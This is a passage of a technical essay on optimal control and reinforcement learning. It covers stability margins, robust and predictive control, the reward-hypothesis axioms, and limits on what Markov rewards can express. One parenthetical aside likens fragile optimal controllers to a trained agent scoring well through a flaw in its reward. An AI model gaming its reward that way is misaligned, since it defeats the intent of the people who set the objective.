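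The regulator also has a *phase margin* of at least 60°. This means that, at the frequency where the feedback loop neither strengthens nor weakens a signal, the signal can arrive a sixth of a cycle late before the system becomes unstable. The delay this allows in units of time also depends on the length of the cycle, so a larger phase margin does not always mean that the system tolerates a longer delay. In the same system, a gain of 2 tolerates a delay of about 0.6 time units. A gain of 20 has a larger phase margin, 87°, but tolerates a delay of only 0.08 because its cycles are much shorter.

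For a magnetic levitation rig, the MIT lecture sets the weight on error to zero, computes the controller that stabilises the rig with the least effort, and then triples its gain, so the controller no longer minimises the original cost. The resulting phase margin is slightly over 80°, compared with less than 30° for a simple hand-tuned controller with a similar peak push.

These guarantees assume that the controller can measure every state variable. Usually it can't, so engineers add a *Kalman filter*, which estimates the state by running a copy of the model alongside the machine and correcting it with each noisy measurement. Feeding these estimates to the regulator gives the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, which minimises expected cost when the model and the noise are as described. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that this combination has no guaranteed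 stability margins.

Doyle's proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one of which a sensor measures. Let q be the weight on the state and σ the strength of the random disturbances that the filter assumes. The regulator's gain is proportional to f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the filter's to d = 2 + √(4 + σ). The system is unstable if the true push exceeds the modelled one by more than the fraction 1/(df). That fraction is always below 1/16, or about 6%. It is 1% when q and σ are both 60, and 0.01% when both are 9,600.

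The formula also suggests why an optimal controller can be so fragile. When a push is slightly stronger than modelled, the filter's estimate is off, and the error passes through both gains on its way round the loop, so their product counts. Minimising the cost does nothing to keep that product small. The expected cost averages over disturbances and sensor noise but treats the model as certain, so tolerance of a wrong model earns no credit. (Something similar happens when a trained agent scores well through a flaw in its reward.)

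Doyle observes that control engineers had often raised q or σ as a rough way of making a design less sensitive, but in this example raising them makes it more sensitive. Doyle proposes designing the filter for fictitious noise, which gives up some of its optimality. This works here if the fictitious noise enters the system at the same point as the push. With enough of this noise, the controller recovers nearly all the regulator's margins. Engineers who use this method are deliberately solving a problem that differs from the real one, because the solution works better on the machine.

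### Putting robustness into the objective

A defender of the cost hypothesis can answer that Doyle's designer should have included uncertainty about the model. If there is a real chance that the push is 10% too strong, the expected cost should average over the possible models too. A controller that goes unstable in some of them then has an infinite expected cost, so minimising that cost rules it out. I think this answer is right about the counterexample, which shows only that a cost computed from one exact model leaves out robustness.

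Recht notes that averaging the cost over the unknowns requires a probability distribution for them, and that control theorists have studied this approach since the 1960s under the name *dual control*. But nobody knows the right distribution of friction coefficients for the floors a robot will encounter. It is often easier to list what might happen than to say how likely each possibility is. *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation* (Tedrake, 2024) gives the example of requiring that a drone not crash as long as gusts stay below 35 miles per hour.

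*Robust control* designs for worst cases of this kind. One version, H-infinity control, treats the problem as a game between the controller and an imaginary opponent, who chooses the disturbance w to maximise the cost minus a penalty of γ²w². A lower γ reduces the penalty and makes the resulting controller more cautious.

For the system dx/dt = x + u + w with both cost weights set to 1, the ordinary regulator has a gain of 2.41, and a disturbance can raise its total cost to as much as 3.4 times the disturbance's energy (the integral of w²). A robust controller designed with γ² = 2 has a gain of 4.45 and keeps this ratio below 2, but when there is no disturbance, its cost for bringing the system back to its target is about 25% higher. Tedrake and Recht both mention that people criticise robust control for this conservatism. Robust control still minimises a cost, but it uses a maximum where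 the cost hypothesis uses an expectation.

### Predictive control

Handling limits on force or position requires another method, *predictive control*. The controller computes the best sequence of pushes over a finite horizon, subject to the limits, but applies only the first one. It then measures the new state and computes again. *Model predictive control (MPC)* describes this repetition as a way to turn a fixed plan into feedback. The course slides *Introduction and Overview* (2019) give the example of a racing car that should minimise its lap time while staying on the road and avoiding other cars. A plan for the whole lap fails if there is an unseen car round the corner, but a controller that keeps replanning can react.

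Lap time is the cost here, and staying on the road and avoiding the other cars are constraints, so the engineer doesn't have to decide how many seconds of lap time a collision is worth. Constrained decision problems in reinforcement learning are attractive for the same reason.

A controller can be optimal for a finite horizon and still let a deviation grow. Suppose the deviation doubles at every step unless the controller acts, so that x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), with q = 1 and r = 10. Over a horizon of one step, a strong push adds more cost than it saves, so the optimal controller pushes weakly and the deviation grows by a factor of 1.82 per step. With a horizon of two steps, the deviation still grows by a factor of 1.37 per step. With a horizon of three steps, it shrinks to 0.84 of its previous size at each step.

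The solution is to add a terminal cost that represents all costs beyond the horizon. MathWorks' *Terminal Weights and Constraints* derives it from the Riccati equation, which makes the finite-horizon problem equivalent to the LQR when no constraints are active. In the example, the terminal weight is 31.3, and even with a one-step horizon, the controller reduces the deviation to 0.48 times its previous value at each step.

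When limits interfere, a common approach also requires each plan to end in a region where the regulator can take over without breaking those limits. At the next step, the controller can reuse the rest of the old plan and add one move by the regulator. If the terminal cost is suitable and the model is right, the planned total cost keeps falling, which proves stability.

A terminal cost of this kind adds no new objective, since it only accounts for costs beyond the short horizon. Other weights in predictive control are plainly settings that engineers adjust to get the response they want. MathWorks' *Tuning Weights* tells engineers to simulate the controller, look at the response and consider changing the weights, for example by penalising changes in a motor's setting more heavily if it should move in smaller increments.

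### Choosing what to penalise

Engineers also choose costs for how easy they are to minimise. *On the Computational Consequences of Cost Function Design in Nonlinear Optimal Control* (Westenbroek, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2022) covers costs of the form ‖y‖² + ε‖u‖², where y is the quantities the designer chooses to penalise. It examines how long a horizon predictive control needs to stabilise the system.

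The required horizon depends on what the rest of the system does while y is held at zero. If the rest settles down by itself, any horizon is sufficient when ε is small enough. If it diverges, the required horizon grows without limit as ε shrinks. Some systems that are unstable to begin with have a minimum horizon that no choice of ε can reduce. The proofs need technical conditions, such as having as many inputs as penalised quantities.

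One of their examples is

dy/dt = −2y + z + u
dz/dt = −10y + z

Without a controller, this system returns to rest. If a controller holds y at zero, however, the second equation becomes dz/dt = z, and z grows exponentially. A predictive controller with a small ε destabilises the system in this way, because it minimises the cost over its horizon by driving y almost exactly to zero.

Westenbroek and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to bring a simulated arm to rest upright. The arm was joined to its motor by a spring, without friction. When the cost penalised the arm's angle, the program quickly learned to stabilise the arm for small values of ε but struggled with large ones. When the cost penalised the motor's angle, the program struggled at every value they tested, with 300,000 samples of experience. Both costs are zero at the same resting position, so they express nearly the same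 goal, but only the cost on the arm's angle was practical to learn from.

Westenbroek (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning for the Control of Real-world Robotic Systems*, reports a larger effect from redesigning a cost. A simulated two-legged robot learned a stable walk from 40,000 steps of experience when its cost included a control Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that should fall as the robot approaches the intended gait. With a typical cost that penalised distance from the intended gait, the robot tracked that gait less accurately even after 620,000 steps.

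### Specification or design tool

Tedrake's course presents the cost as the specification and gives three reasons for using optimal control: it applies to almost any system, it describes complex behaviour concisely, and computers can solve the resulting problems. Chen's lecture slides add that performance becomes explicit because the engineer defines the performance index in advance. An optimum is also useful to engineers who don't plan to build the optimal controller. Bernhardsson and Åström point out in *Control System Design* that it gives an absolute scale of merit by showing how well any controller could do.

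Tuning does not by itself refute this view. People often don't know how much accuracy they would give up to save effort until they see the options, so an engineer who changes r after watching a simulation may be discovering a preference. That explanation fits the cart example better than the brick example, because the customer for the brick had asked for 2% overshoot before anyone chose a weight.

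Recht (2026), in *Maximum Principles*, describes optimal control as finding a tractable optimisation problem that is "close enough to what you really want". PID control, the older alternative, fixes the form of the controller, and the engineer tunes its gains, which set how strongly it reacts to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. In optimal control, the engineer tunes the costs instead. Recht (2026), in *At least it's an ethos?*, accepts that this is convenient, since the weight matrices Q and R are easier to handle than a few dozen gains with no clear relation between them. But optimal control remains one tool among several. Most problems of realistic size cannot be solved exactly, and robustness comes from years of simulation and pilot programmes.

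The two views are closer than they sound. Tedrake's specification is a scalar cost "plus a list of constraints", and Recht would put whatever matters into the cost, the constraints or the method of solution. Which view fits better also depends on the cost. Roboticists first used optimal control for jobs such as finding minimum-time paths for factory arms that pick up parts and put them down. A manufacturer that cuts the cycle from 3 seconds to 2.5, within the arm's limits, has what it wanted and needn't inspect the path. But a customer offered a lower total of x² + 0.43v² + u² would need to see how the brick moved before accepting it.

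## When preferences can be written as a sum of rewards

If a customer has to watch the brick move before accepting a controller, nobody has yet turned that customer's preferences into a cost. Suppose we knew which outcome the customer preferred in every possible pair. Bowling and colleagues worked out when a sum of rewards can reproduce such a ranking. Of the five conditions in their theorem, four come from the standard theory of rational choice and apply to whole courses of events. The fifth is about how value builds up from step to step, and it does not hold for some ordinary preferences, such as wanting to see two museums.

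### From a ranking to a utility

As before, a goal is a ranking of lotteries over histories. The theorem assumes that histories are finite. A *transition* is one observation together with the action that follows it. A robot faces a lottery when it sets off towards a puddle that may have dried up. The environment and the policy together determine which lottery the agent faces, and the goal determines how good that lottery is.

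John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the first four axioms in the 1940s. Three possible histories for the delivery robot, from best to worst, are that it arrives dry, that it arrives wet, and that it gets stuck in the yard.

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent. Having no view is not allowed.
- *Transitivity*: if dry is at least as good as wet, and wet at least as good as stuck, then dry is at least as good as stuck.
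- *Independence*: mixing both options with the same third option doesn't change their order. A designer who prefers dry to wet must also prefer an even chance of dry or stuck to an even chance of wet or stuck.
- *Continuity*: there is a break-even point. For some probability p, the designer is indifferent between arriving wet for certain and a gamble that gives dry with probability p and stuck otherwise.

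These axioms are enough to build a utility function. Give dry a utility of 1 and stuck a utility of 0. If the designer's break-even probability for wet is 0.9, then wet has a utility of 0.9. Every other history gets its number in the same way, and the utility of a lottery is the average over its histories. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference relation satisfies the four axioms exactly when such a function exists, and that only its zero and its unit are arbitrary. (Completeness, independence and continuity all have critics, whose best cases involve several goals, risk or absolute limits.)

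These four axioms already give the history-dependent reward from earlier, in which the reward for each step is the change in utility it brings. But they don't relate the utility of one history to that of any other, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. With 10 possible transitions at each step, there are 10²⁰ histories of 20 steps, and each may need its own number. An agent would have to remember its complete history, and it would learn very little from experience because it would almost never meet the same history twice.

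### The fifth axiom

A reward that depends only on the latest transition needs a further condition, which Bowling and colleagues call *temporal γ-indifference*. Write t·A for the lottery A with the transition t placed in front of it. In terms of utility, the condition is

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) (u(A) − u(B))

for every transition t and all lotteries A and B, where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. Putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them. The factor by which it shrinks may depend on the step but not on the futures.

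An axiom about preferences shouldn't mention utilities, which nobody can observe. Moving the negative terms across gives u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A). Dividing by 1 + γ(t) makes the weights on each side add up to 1, so each side is now the utility of a lottery, and the condition becomes an indifference between two lotteries:

[1/(1+γ(t))] t·A + [γ(t)/(1+γ(t))] B ∼ [1/(1+γ(t))] t·B + [γ(t)/(1+γ(t))] A

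Let t be an hour's wait at the gate, A a dry arrival and B a wet one. If γ(t) is 1, both sides are coin tosses. The first is between a dry arrival after the wait and a wet arrival at once. The second is between a wet arrival after the wait and a dry arrival at once. Both offer an even chance of waiting and an even chance of staying dry, and the designer must not care which arrival the wait delays. A designer who wants the good outcome sooner has a γ(t) below 1. At 0.5, each side gives the delayed arrival a probability of two thirds and the immediate one a third, so the designer accepts a delay to every dry arrival only if a dry arrival becomes twice as likely.

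The proof is short. Set the utility of the empty history to 0, and let r(t) be the utility of the history that consists of t alone. If B is the empty history, the condition turns into

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

for any history h. Applying this repeatedly to a history of three transitions gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁) r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂) r(t₃), which is a discounted sum of Markov rewards. The converse holds too. If utility has this form, r(t) cancels whenever two futures share the same first step, and the fifth axiom follows. A preference relation therefore satisfies all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward and a discount of this kind represent it. The current version of the paper comes with a proof of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

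With 10 possible transitions, 20 numbers now replace the 10²⁰. Bowling and colleagues also give a procedure for finding them. The reward of a transition t is its utility on its own, u(t). Its discount is γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1 whenever u(t) is not 0, where t·t is the transition happening twice in a row. If one soaking has a utility of −2 and two in a row have a utility of −3.8, the discount for a soaking is 0.9.

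The discount factor has to vary because some steps last longer than others and some end the task. If value falls by 1% an hour, a one-hour step has a factor of 0.99 and a ten-hour step has a factor of about 0.90. The final move of a game needs a factor of 0, whatever the factor was before. A factor of 1 throughout gives an undiscounted total, which also covers tasks judged by average reward per step.

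### Earlier theorems

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had already argued that rationality does not require a fixed discount. In the main example, an agent walks forever along a low, middle or high path on the side of a cliff, and these paths have utilities of 100, 0 and 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back, and the routes with jumps have their own utilities. If a designer uses a discount factor of 0.9 and chooses rewards to fit the utilities of the high path and the routes with jumps, the low and middle paths get values of −30 and −20. Both values are far from the true utilities, and they rank the two paths in the wrong order. Every other fixed discount factor below 1 also reverses their order.

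Pitis defines preferences over *prospects* rather than histories. A prospect is a starting state together with a policy, whereas a history shows only what happened. If an agent ran along the edge of the cliff and did not fall, it is unclear whether to judge the run by its outcome or by the risk. The central axiom, *dynamic consistency*, requires that choosing an action should not change how the agent ranks its plans for afterwards. The utilities before and after the action therefore rank all lotteries over those plans alike, so they can differ only in their zero and their unit. The shift in the zero is the reward for the action, and the change of unit is its discount.

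Pitis allows this discount to exceed 1 at some steps, provided that later rewards eventually count for less and less. Some economists had capped it at 1 because repeating a step with a factor of 2 ten times before a reward would multiply the reward's value by about a thousand, and more repetitions would raise it without limit. Pitis replies that many such repetitions are impossible. For example, a chess program doesn't need to value a game in which every move is e4, because no such game can be played.

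Pitis also proves that, for any fixed discount factor below 1, exactly one reward function gives the best policy and its values correctly. This is enough for the cost hypothesis, which concerns only the best behaviour. But calculating this reward requires the true utility of the best policy from every state, so the problem must already have been solved. The reward may also rank the other policies in the wrong order, as in the cliff example. This matters for an agent that never finds the best policy, and Pitis thinks this may be true of every general-purpose agent.

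Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh returned to ranking histories and derived Pitis's form of utility by adding only one axiom, *memorylessness*. They also showed which stronger conditions simplify the utility further.

| Condition added to the first four axioms | What it requires | Resulting utility |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | A shared past never changes how two futures compare | Reward plus a positive multiple of what follows |
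| Additivity | A shared past never changes how much better one future is than another | Plain sum of rewards |
| Path-obliviousness | Only the starting and final states count | A number for the final state minus one for the starting state |

They give chess and freestyle swimming as examples of path-obliviousness, in contrast to gymnastics and figure skating, where the judges mark the whole performance.

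Bowling and colleagues proved that their fifth axiom is equivalent to additivity when γ is always 1, and to memorylessness when γ may be any positive number. A γ of 0, which represents an ending such as the end of a game, needs separate treatment. Nothing after the end makes any difference, so two futures that differed in value before the final move are equal after it, and memorylessness as first stated rules this out. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, restate the condition to allow for such endings. They also give a version of the fifth axiom for a fixed discount, as does *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025). The 2023 theorem added generality by covering environments that the agent observes only in part and by defining the goal before anyone has specified an environment.

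### Two museums

Suppose a tourist wants to visit each of two museums once, and sees no point in visiting only one. Let a be a visit to the first museum and b a visit to the second. The histories ab and ba have a utility of 1, and a, b, aa and bb have a utility of 0. Because these preferences come from a utility function, they satisfy the first four axioms.

They do not satisfy the fifth. Putting a visit to the first museum before b and before a gives ab and aa. The utilities of ab and aa differ by 1, but those of b and a differ by 0, and multiplying 0 by a discount cannot give 1. The reward formula fails in the same way. Each visit alone has a utility of 0, so r(a) and r(b) are both 0. The formula therefore gives the full tour a total of 0, the same as staying in the hotel.

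Allowing multipliers above 1 doesn't help. Suppose we fudge the example and give each single visit a utility of 0.1. A multiplier of 9 then gives the full tour 0.1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1, as intended. But two visits to the first museum also come to 1. The reward has no way of registering that the second visit should be to a different place. (If the state includes a record of the museums already seen, an ordinary reward works.)

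This visitor doesn't seem irrational to me. Yesterday's visit may have no effect on tomorrow's opening hours or bus times and still be the reason one museum is now worth seeing and the other isn't. So I don't think that a present state containing everything relevant to predicting the future must also contain everything needed to compare futures, though Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh find that assumption reasonable.

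An unprompted change of mind is the usual sign of irrationality over time, and the visitor shows none. At breakfast the visitor plans to do a and then b, and at lunch, having done a, still wants b. Bowling and colleagues prove that independence alone guarantees this consistency. Someone whose preferences satisfy independence ranks what could follow a history in the same way whether that history is hypothetical or has already happened. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also includes dynamic consistency among its axioms for preferences that depend on the past, so such preferences are compatible with consistent planning.

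The fifth axiom is closely related to stationarity, which economists often treat as a requirement of rationality. Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, doubts that stationarity has much appeal by itself. It implies that someone who prefers the sequence of meals (fish, vegetables, fish) to (vegetables, fish, vegetables) must keep that preference whatever they ate beforehand, but someone who has just eaten fish may prefer the second sequence. Callender also points out that violating stationarity doesn't make a person exploitable, because it involves two preferences held at the same time, not a reversal between two times.

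Callender then derives stationarity from the idea that the timing of a good should not matter in itself, though he goes on to criticise the derivation. Even if the derivation is sound, it wouldn't count against the museum visitor, because it concerns when a single reward arrives, and the visitor may be indifferent to dates. The visitor cares that the two visits go together, which economists call *intertemporal complementarity*. Pitis notes that older theories of discounting excluded it by assumption.

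The fifth axiom is therefore better understood as a limit on what a reward with no memory can express than as a rule of rationality. Pitis similarly suggests that the corresponding assumption in his own theorem can be seen as a constraint on the agent's design.

### Cycles and money pumps

The case for transitivity as a rule of rationality is stronger. The standard defence is that anyone who violates it can be made to pay for nothing. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who starts with A. This person will swap A for C, then C for B, and then pay a small fee to swap B for A. They end up with A again but less money, and the swaps can be repeated. The book also gives arguments of this kind for completeness and independence, but for continuity it gives only "almost" a money pump.

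One reply is that a sensible person would foresee the exploitation. Suppose that refusing a swap ends the trading. Someone holding C who thinks ahead realises that accepting B will lead to paying for A, which is worse than keeping C. So they accept the first swap, refuse the second and keep C, having paid nothing. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, accepts this reply but constructs another pump that works even on people who think ahead, provided the exploiter keeps making offers after a refusal.

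Thinking ahead in this way has a weakness, because it assumes that people would still trust their own good sense in situations they could reach only by acting foolishly. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, give a later money pump that avoids this problem.

Another reply is that a person can make a plan and stick to it. Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit a person who does this, but denies that rationality requires it, since he thinks rationality applies to one action at a time. He also questions whether being exploitable always proves that someone is irrational. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that someone who remembers starting with A can refuse to pay to get it back.

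The last objection is much weaker in the setting of Bowling and colleagues, where the options are whole histories. Having A after three swaps and a fee is a different history from having kept A all along, so a person who refuses the final swap may still have a transitive ranking of histories. A cycle among histories is harder to defend, even without an exploiter, because a person offered all three histories in the cycle would prefer another to whichever one they picked.

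A cyclical goal is the more serious problem for a designer. It picks out no best behaviour, so it gives the agent no task, and the cost hypothesis is hardly at fault for failing to specify one. Such goals can arise when sensible people combine their preferences. If three engineers rank three designs as ABC, BCA and CAB, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The engineers need a method other than pairwise voting to settle on a goal before anyone can write a reward for it.

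People's choices often violate the axioms, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in many experiments. Bowling and colleagues answer that having a goal is different from behaving well in pursuit of it. That answer is fair, but it makes the theorem harder to apply, since a designer can't then assume that people's choices reveal their goals.

### The agent's goals and the designer's

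So far, the agent that maximises the reward has also been the one that holds the preferences. Bowling and colleagues call these *subjective goals*. The histories consist of the agent's own observations and actions, so the agent can compute its own reward.

With *objective goals*, the preferences belong to a designer, who has a separate stream of observations. Suppose the delivery robot has no sensor for water, but its designer watches the yard through a camera and ranks what the camera shows. If that ranking satisfies the five axioms, the theorem again gives a reward and a discount, now defined on the designer's observations. The designer sends the resulting numbers to the robot.

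In this version, the designer applies the discount before sending each number, so the robot only has to add up what it receives. With a discount factor of 0.9, a soaking on the second step brings 0.9 of the full penalty, and the same soaking on the twentieth step brings about 0.14 of it. The robot doesn't see the water or why the penalty has shrunk. The theorem guarantees that the sum of the numbers matches the designer's preferences, but not that the robot can learn from the numbers how to satisfy them.

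The designer's observations can also include things that the robot doesn't track, such as which museums it has already visited. The fifth axiom then applies to a richer stream of observations, so a goal that violates it given only the robot's observations may satisfy it given the designer's.

### What "settling" the hypothesis meant

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues aim to specify the "implicit requirements on goals" that the hypothesis needs, as their conference slides put it. They state at the outset that they will not give a yes-or-no answer on the hypothesis itself. A critic now has to say which axiom a goal violates, or which assumption behind the theorem is wrong.

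*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the words of a language. A reward of 7 has no meaning of its own, just as a string of letters has none until a language gives it one. On this account, the meaning of a reward function is the preference it produces over ways of behaving, so two different reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same preference. The theorem is then a result about what one notation can express, given certain rules for reading it.

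Those rules are a matter of choice. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some point on, the history it has produced so far is always at least as good as the other's. Abel and Ho call this natural but "just one choice". This rule can leave two policies unranked. Suppose rewards are not discounted, and one policy earns 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, while the other earns 0.5 once and then nothing. The first policy's total alternates between 1 and 0, and the second's stays at 0.5. Neither total stays ahead, so the rule ranks neither policy above the other, even though the designer can rank every pair of lotteries. Pitis avoids such cases with an axiom that requires utilities to converge.

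The scope of an axiom is also a choice. Some learning algorithms add a bonus for acting unpredictably, which conflicts with the independence axiom if that axiom covers the agent's own random choices. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies independence only to randomness in the environment, and the bonus then follows from the axioms.

Abel and Ho also observe that this work has largely left out how hard a preference is to compute and how long it takes to write down. Notations with the same meaning can differ a lot in these ways. Someone who wants to eat out less may find it easier to plan around cooking at home more, although the two goals are nearly the same.

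The procedure for constructing a reward leaves much of the work to the people using it. For a robot with a thousand possible transitions, someone has to supply break-even odds for about two thousand short histories. A camera with only 100 black-and-white pixels can produce about 10³⁰ different images, each of which counts as a separate observation. The theorem assigns a reward to every one, but the designer still has to find a rule for those rewards that is short enough to write down.

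## Tasks that no reward on the current state can express

Two years before Bowling and colleagues published their theorem, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, looked for counterexamples in small, fully specified environments. They imagined a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants from a learning agent, Bob, but can tell him only through Markov rewards, which do not depend on earlier steps. The researchers found some tasks that take one short sentence to describe but that no such reward can express.

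### Three kinds of task

Abel and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions and a fixed discount factor. They consider deterministic policies, which assign one action to each state, and define a policy's value as its expected discounted return from the start state. Alice can describe a task in three ways.

- *A set of acceptable policies.* A reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies have the same value and every other policy has a lower one. In a lenient version, the acceptable policies may differ in value, as long as each of them beats every unacceptable one.
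- *An ordering of policies.* Alice can mark some policies as excellent, some as adequate and some as ones to avoid, and she need not rank every pair. The values must follow her order.
- *An ordering of trajectories.* A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions of a fixed length. Alice might want the agent to reach a goal safely within 30 steps or, failing that, a halfway point within 20. The returns must follow her order.

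If the task is only to make one given policy optimal, it is enough to reward the actions that policy takes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call the question of whether a reward can express the task "rather trivial" in this case. The question is harder when Alice would accept several policies or cares how the other policies rank.

The main theorem is that, for each kind of task, some environment has a task of that kind that no Markov reward can express. Abel and Ho restate it informally as a result about every finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with one state and two actions, for example, Alice can accept the first action, the second or both, and a reward can express each of these choices.

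### Always moving in the same direction

A robot moves around a grid, and its state is the cell it occupies. It may go left, right, up or down, but it must always move in the same direction, so four policies are acceptable.

Suppose the robot may start in any cell. If "always right" is optimal, then moving right must be a best action in every cell. The same goes for the other three directions. So if all four policies are optimal, all four directions are best actions in every cell, and every policy is optimal, including one that moves the robot in circles.

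Skalse and Abate's general rule is that a set of policies can be exactly the optimal ones for a reward only if it consists of all the policies that pick from a fixed list of allowed actions in each state. A reward can therefore allow both right and up in a cell, but it can't allow right there only if the robot also goes right in the next cell.

In a short account of the work for DeepMind, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot that should go all the way round a central obstacle, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Both routes pass through every cell of the ring, so for both to be optimal, each direction must be an optimal action in every cell. But then stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells is also optimal, although the robot never completes the circuit.

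### A different action in each of two states

The other example has only two states and two actions. A robot starts in the first of two rooms, each with buttons 1 and 2, and alternates between the rooms whatever it presses. Policy 12 presses button 1 in the first room and button 2 in the second, and V12 is its value. Alice wants the robot to press a different button in each room, so she accepts policies 12 and 21 and rejects 11 and 22.

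With a discount factor of 0.9, the visits to the first room have a total weight of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.26, and those to the second room about 4.74. If r(1, i) is the reward for pressing button i in the first room and r(2, j) the reward for pressing button j in the second, then

V*ij* = 5.26 r(1, i) + 4.74 r(2, j)

Policies 12 and 21 together use each of the four rewards once, and so do policies 11 and 22. Therefore

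V12 + V21 = V11 + V22

If 12 and 21 are both optimal with value V, the right-hand side is 2V. Neither 11 nor 22 can have a value above V, so both must have value V, which makes the two unwanted policies optimal as well. The lenient version fails too, because if 12 and 21 each had a higher value than both 11 and 22, the two sums could not be equal. The same equation holds for the returns of two-step trajectories, so this example proves the theorem for all three kinds of task.

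The equation assumes that the buttons don't affect where the robot goes. If they do, the two sums can differ, but Abel and colleagues report that no change to the movements or the discount factor makes the task expressible. This is because we can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its value. A path of such changes must therefore link the acceptable policies, and every policy along it must be acceptable too. Policies 12 and 21 differ in both rooms, so any path between them goes through 11 or 22, which are unacceptable. The four policies on the grid differ in every cell, so they fail for the same reason.

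The tourist who wanted to see two different museums had a preference of the same form. Bowling and colleagues likewise trace the failure in the two rooms to their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference.

Suppose the task changes slightly, so that Alice rejects only 22. A reward of 1 for button 1 and 0 for button 2 then satisfies the lenient version, because it gives 11 a value of 10, 12 a value of 5.26, 21 a value of 4.74 and 22 a value of 0. No reward satisfies the strict version, because if 11, 12 and 21 have equal values, the equation gives 22 the same value.

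### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

For a given policy, the environment determines how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later occasions discounted. The value of the policy is the sum of the rewards weighted by these frequencies, as with 5.26 and 4.74 above. The frequencies are known and the rewards are not, so every condition on the values is a linear condition on the rewards. Abel and colleagues can therefore search for a reward with a *linear program*, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints:

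maximise ε, subject to
V(g) = V(g′) for all acceptable policies g and g′
V(b) + ε ≤ V(g) for every unacceptable policy b

The rewards must stay within a fixed range, because otherwise scaling them up could make ε arbitrarily large. If the largest possible ε is positive, the program's solution gives a reward that expresses the task. Otherwise, no such reward exists. In the two-room example, the constraints include V11 + ε ≤ V12 and V22 + ε ≤ V21. Adding them gives V11 + V22 + 2ε ≤ V12 + V21, and since V11 + V22 equals V12 + V21, ε cannot be above 0.

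The full program would be enormous, because ten states and four actions allow about a million policies. Abel and colleagues compare the acceptable policies only with their *fringe*, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Each acceptable policy has at most 30 of these here. This is enough because any unacceptable policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal. The last policy in this sequence before it enters the acceptable set is in the fringe, and it is at least as good as the original policy. Since the program places every fringe policy below every acceptable one, the original policy must be below them too.

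Similar programs handle the two kinds of ordering, and all three run in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. But that size includes Alice's description of the task, which is long if she has to order a million policies. The programs also require that she know exactly how the environment responds to every action, and that the rewards can take any value. If Alice can use only a few values, such as 0 and 1, designing a reward for an ordering of policies becomes NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

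*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) treats the lenient version geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its discounted frequencies, and a reward with a pass mark is a flat boundary through the space. A flat boundary can separate the acceptable points from the unacceptable ones exactly when the regions spanned by the two sets do not touch. In the two rooms, the four policies are the corners of a parallelogram, with the wanted policies at opposite corners. The diagonals cross, so one flat boundary cannot separate the wanted policies from the others, but two can. If each press of button 2 scores 1, Miura's pair of limits can be set at discounted totals of 2 and 8, which admits 12 and 21 and rules out 11, with a total of 0, and 22, with a total of 10.

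### How often random tasks fail

Abel and colleagues also ran their program on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, with 200 tasks for each data point. The environments usually had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and most tasks had two acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some tasks were inexpressible. The lenient version succeeded more often than the strict one. Fewer tasks were expressible as the number of acceptable policies grew, and especially as those policies became less alike.

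The rule about single-state changes explains that last result. Four states and three actions allow 81 policies. Each policy can be paired with 80 others, only 8 of which differ from it in a single state, so the rule alone excludes 90% of random pairs. With ten states and four actions, it excludes more than 99.99%.

Inexpressible tasks are therefore very common among all possible tasks. They may not be common among the tasks people set, because two policies drawn at random share nothing that would make someone accept both. Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends may depend on the environments they chose.

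In a second experiment, an agent learned to cross a small grid with a goal, a wall and a fire. Its moves slipped sideways 35% of the time. Alice accepted two very cautious policies, under which the agent moves along the fire's edge only by aiming sideways until a slip carries it forward. With a reward from the linear program, the agent quickly learned one of these policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. As Abel and colleagues partly acknowledge, the designed reward had an unfair advantage, because it was computed from the policies Alice had accepted.

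### One task in several environments

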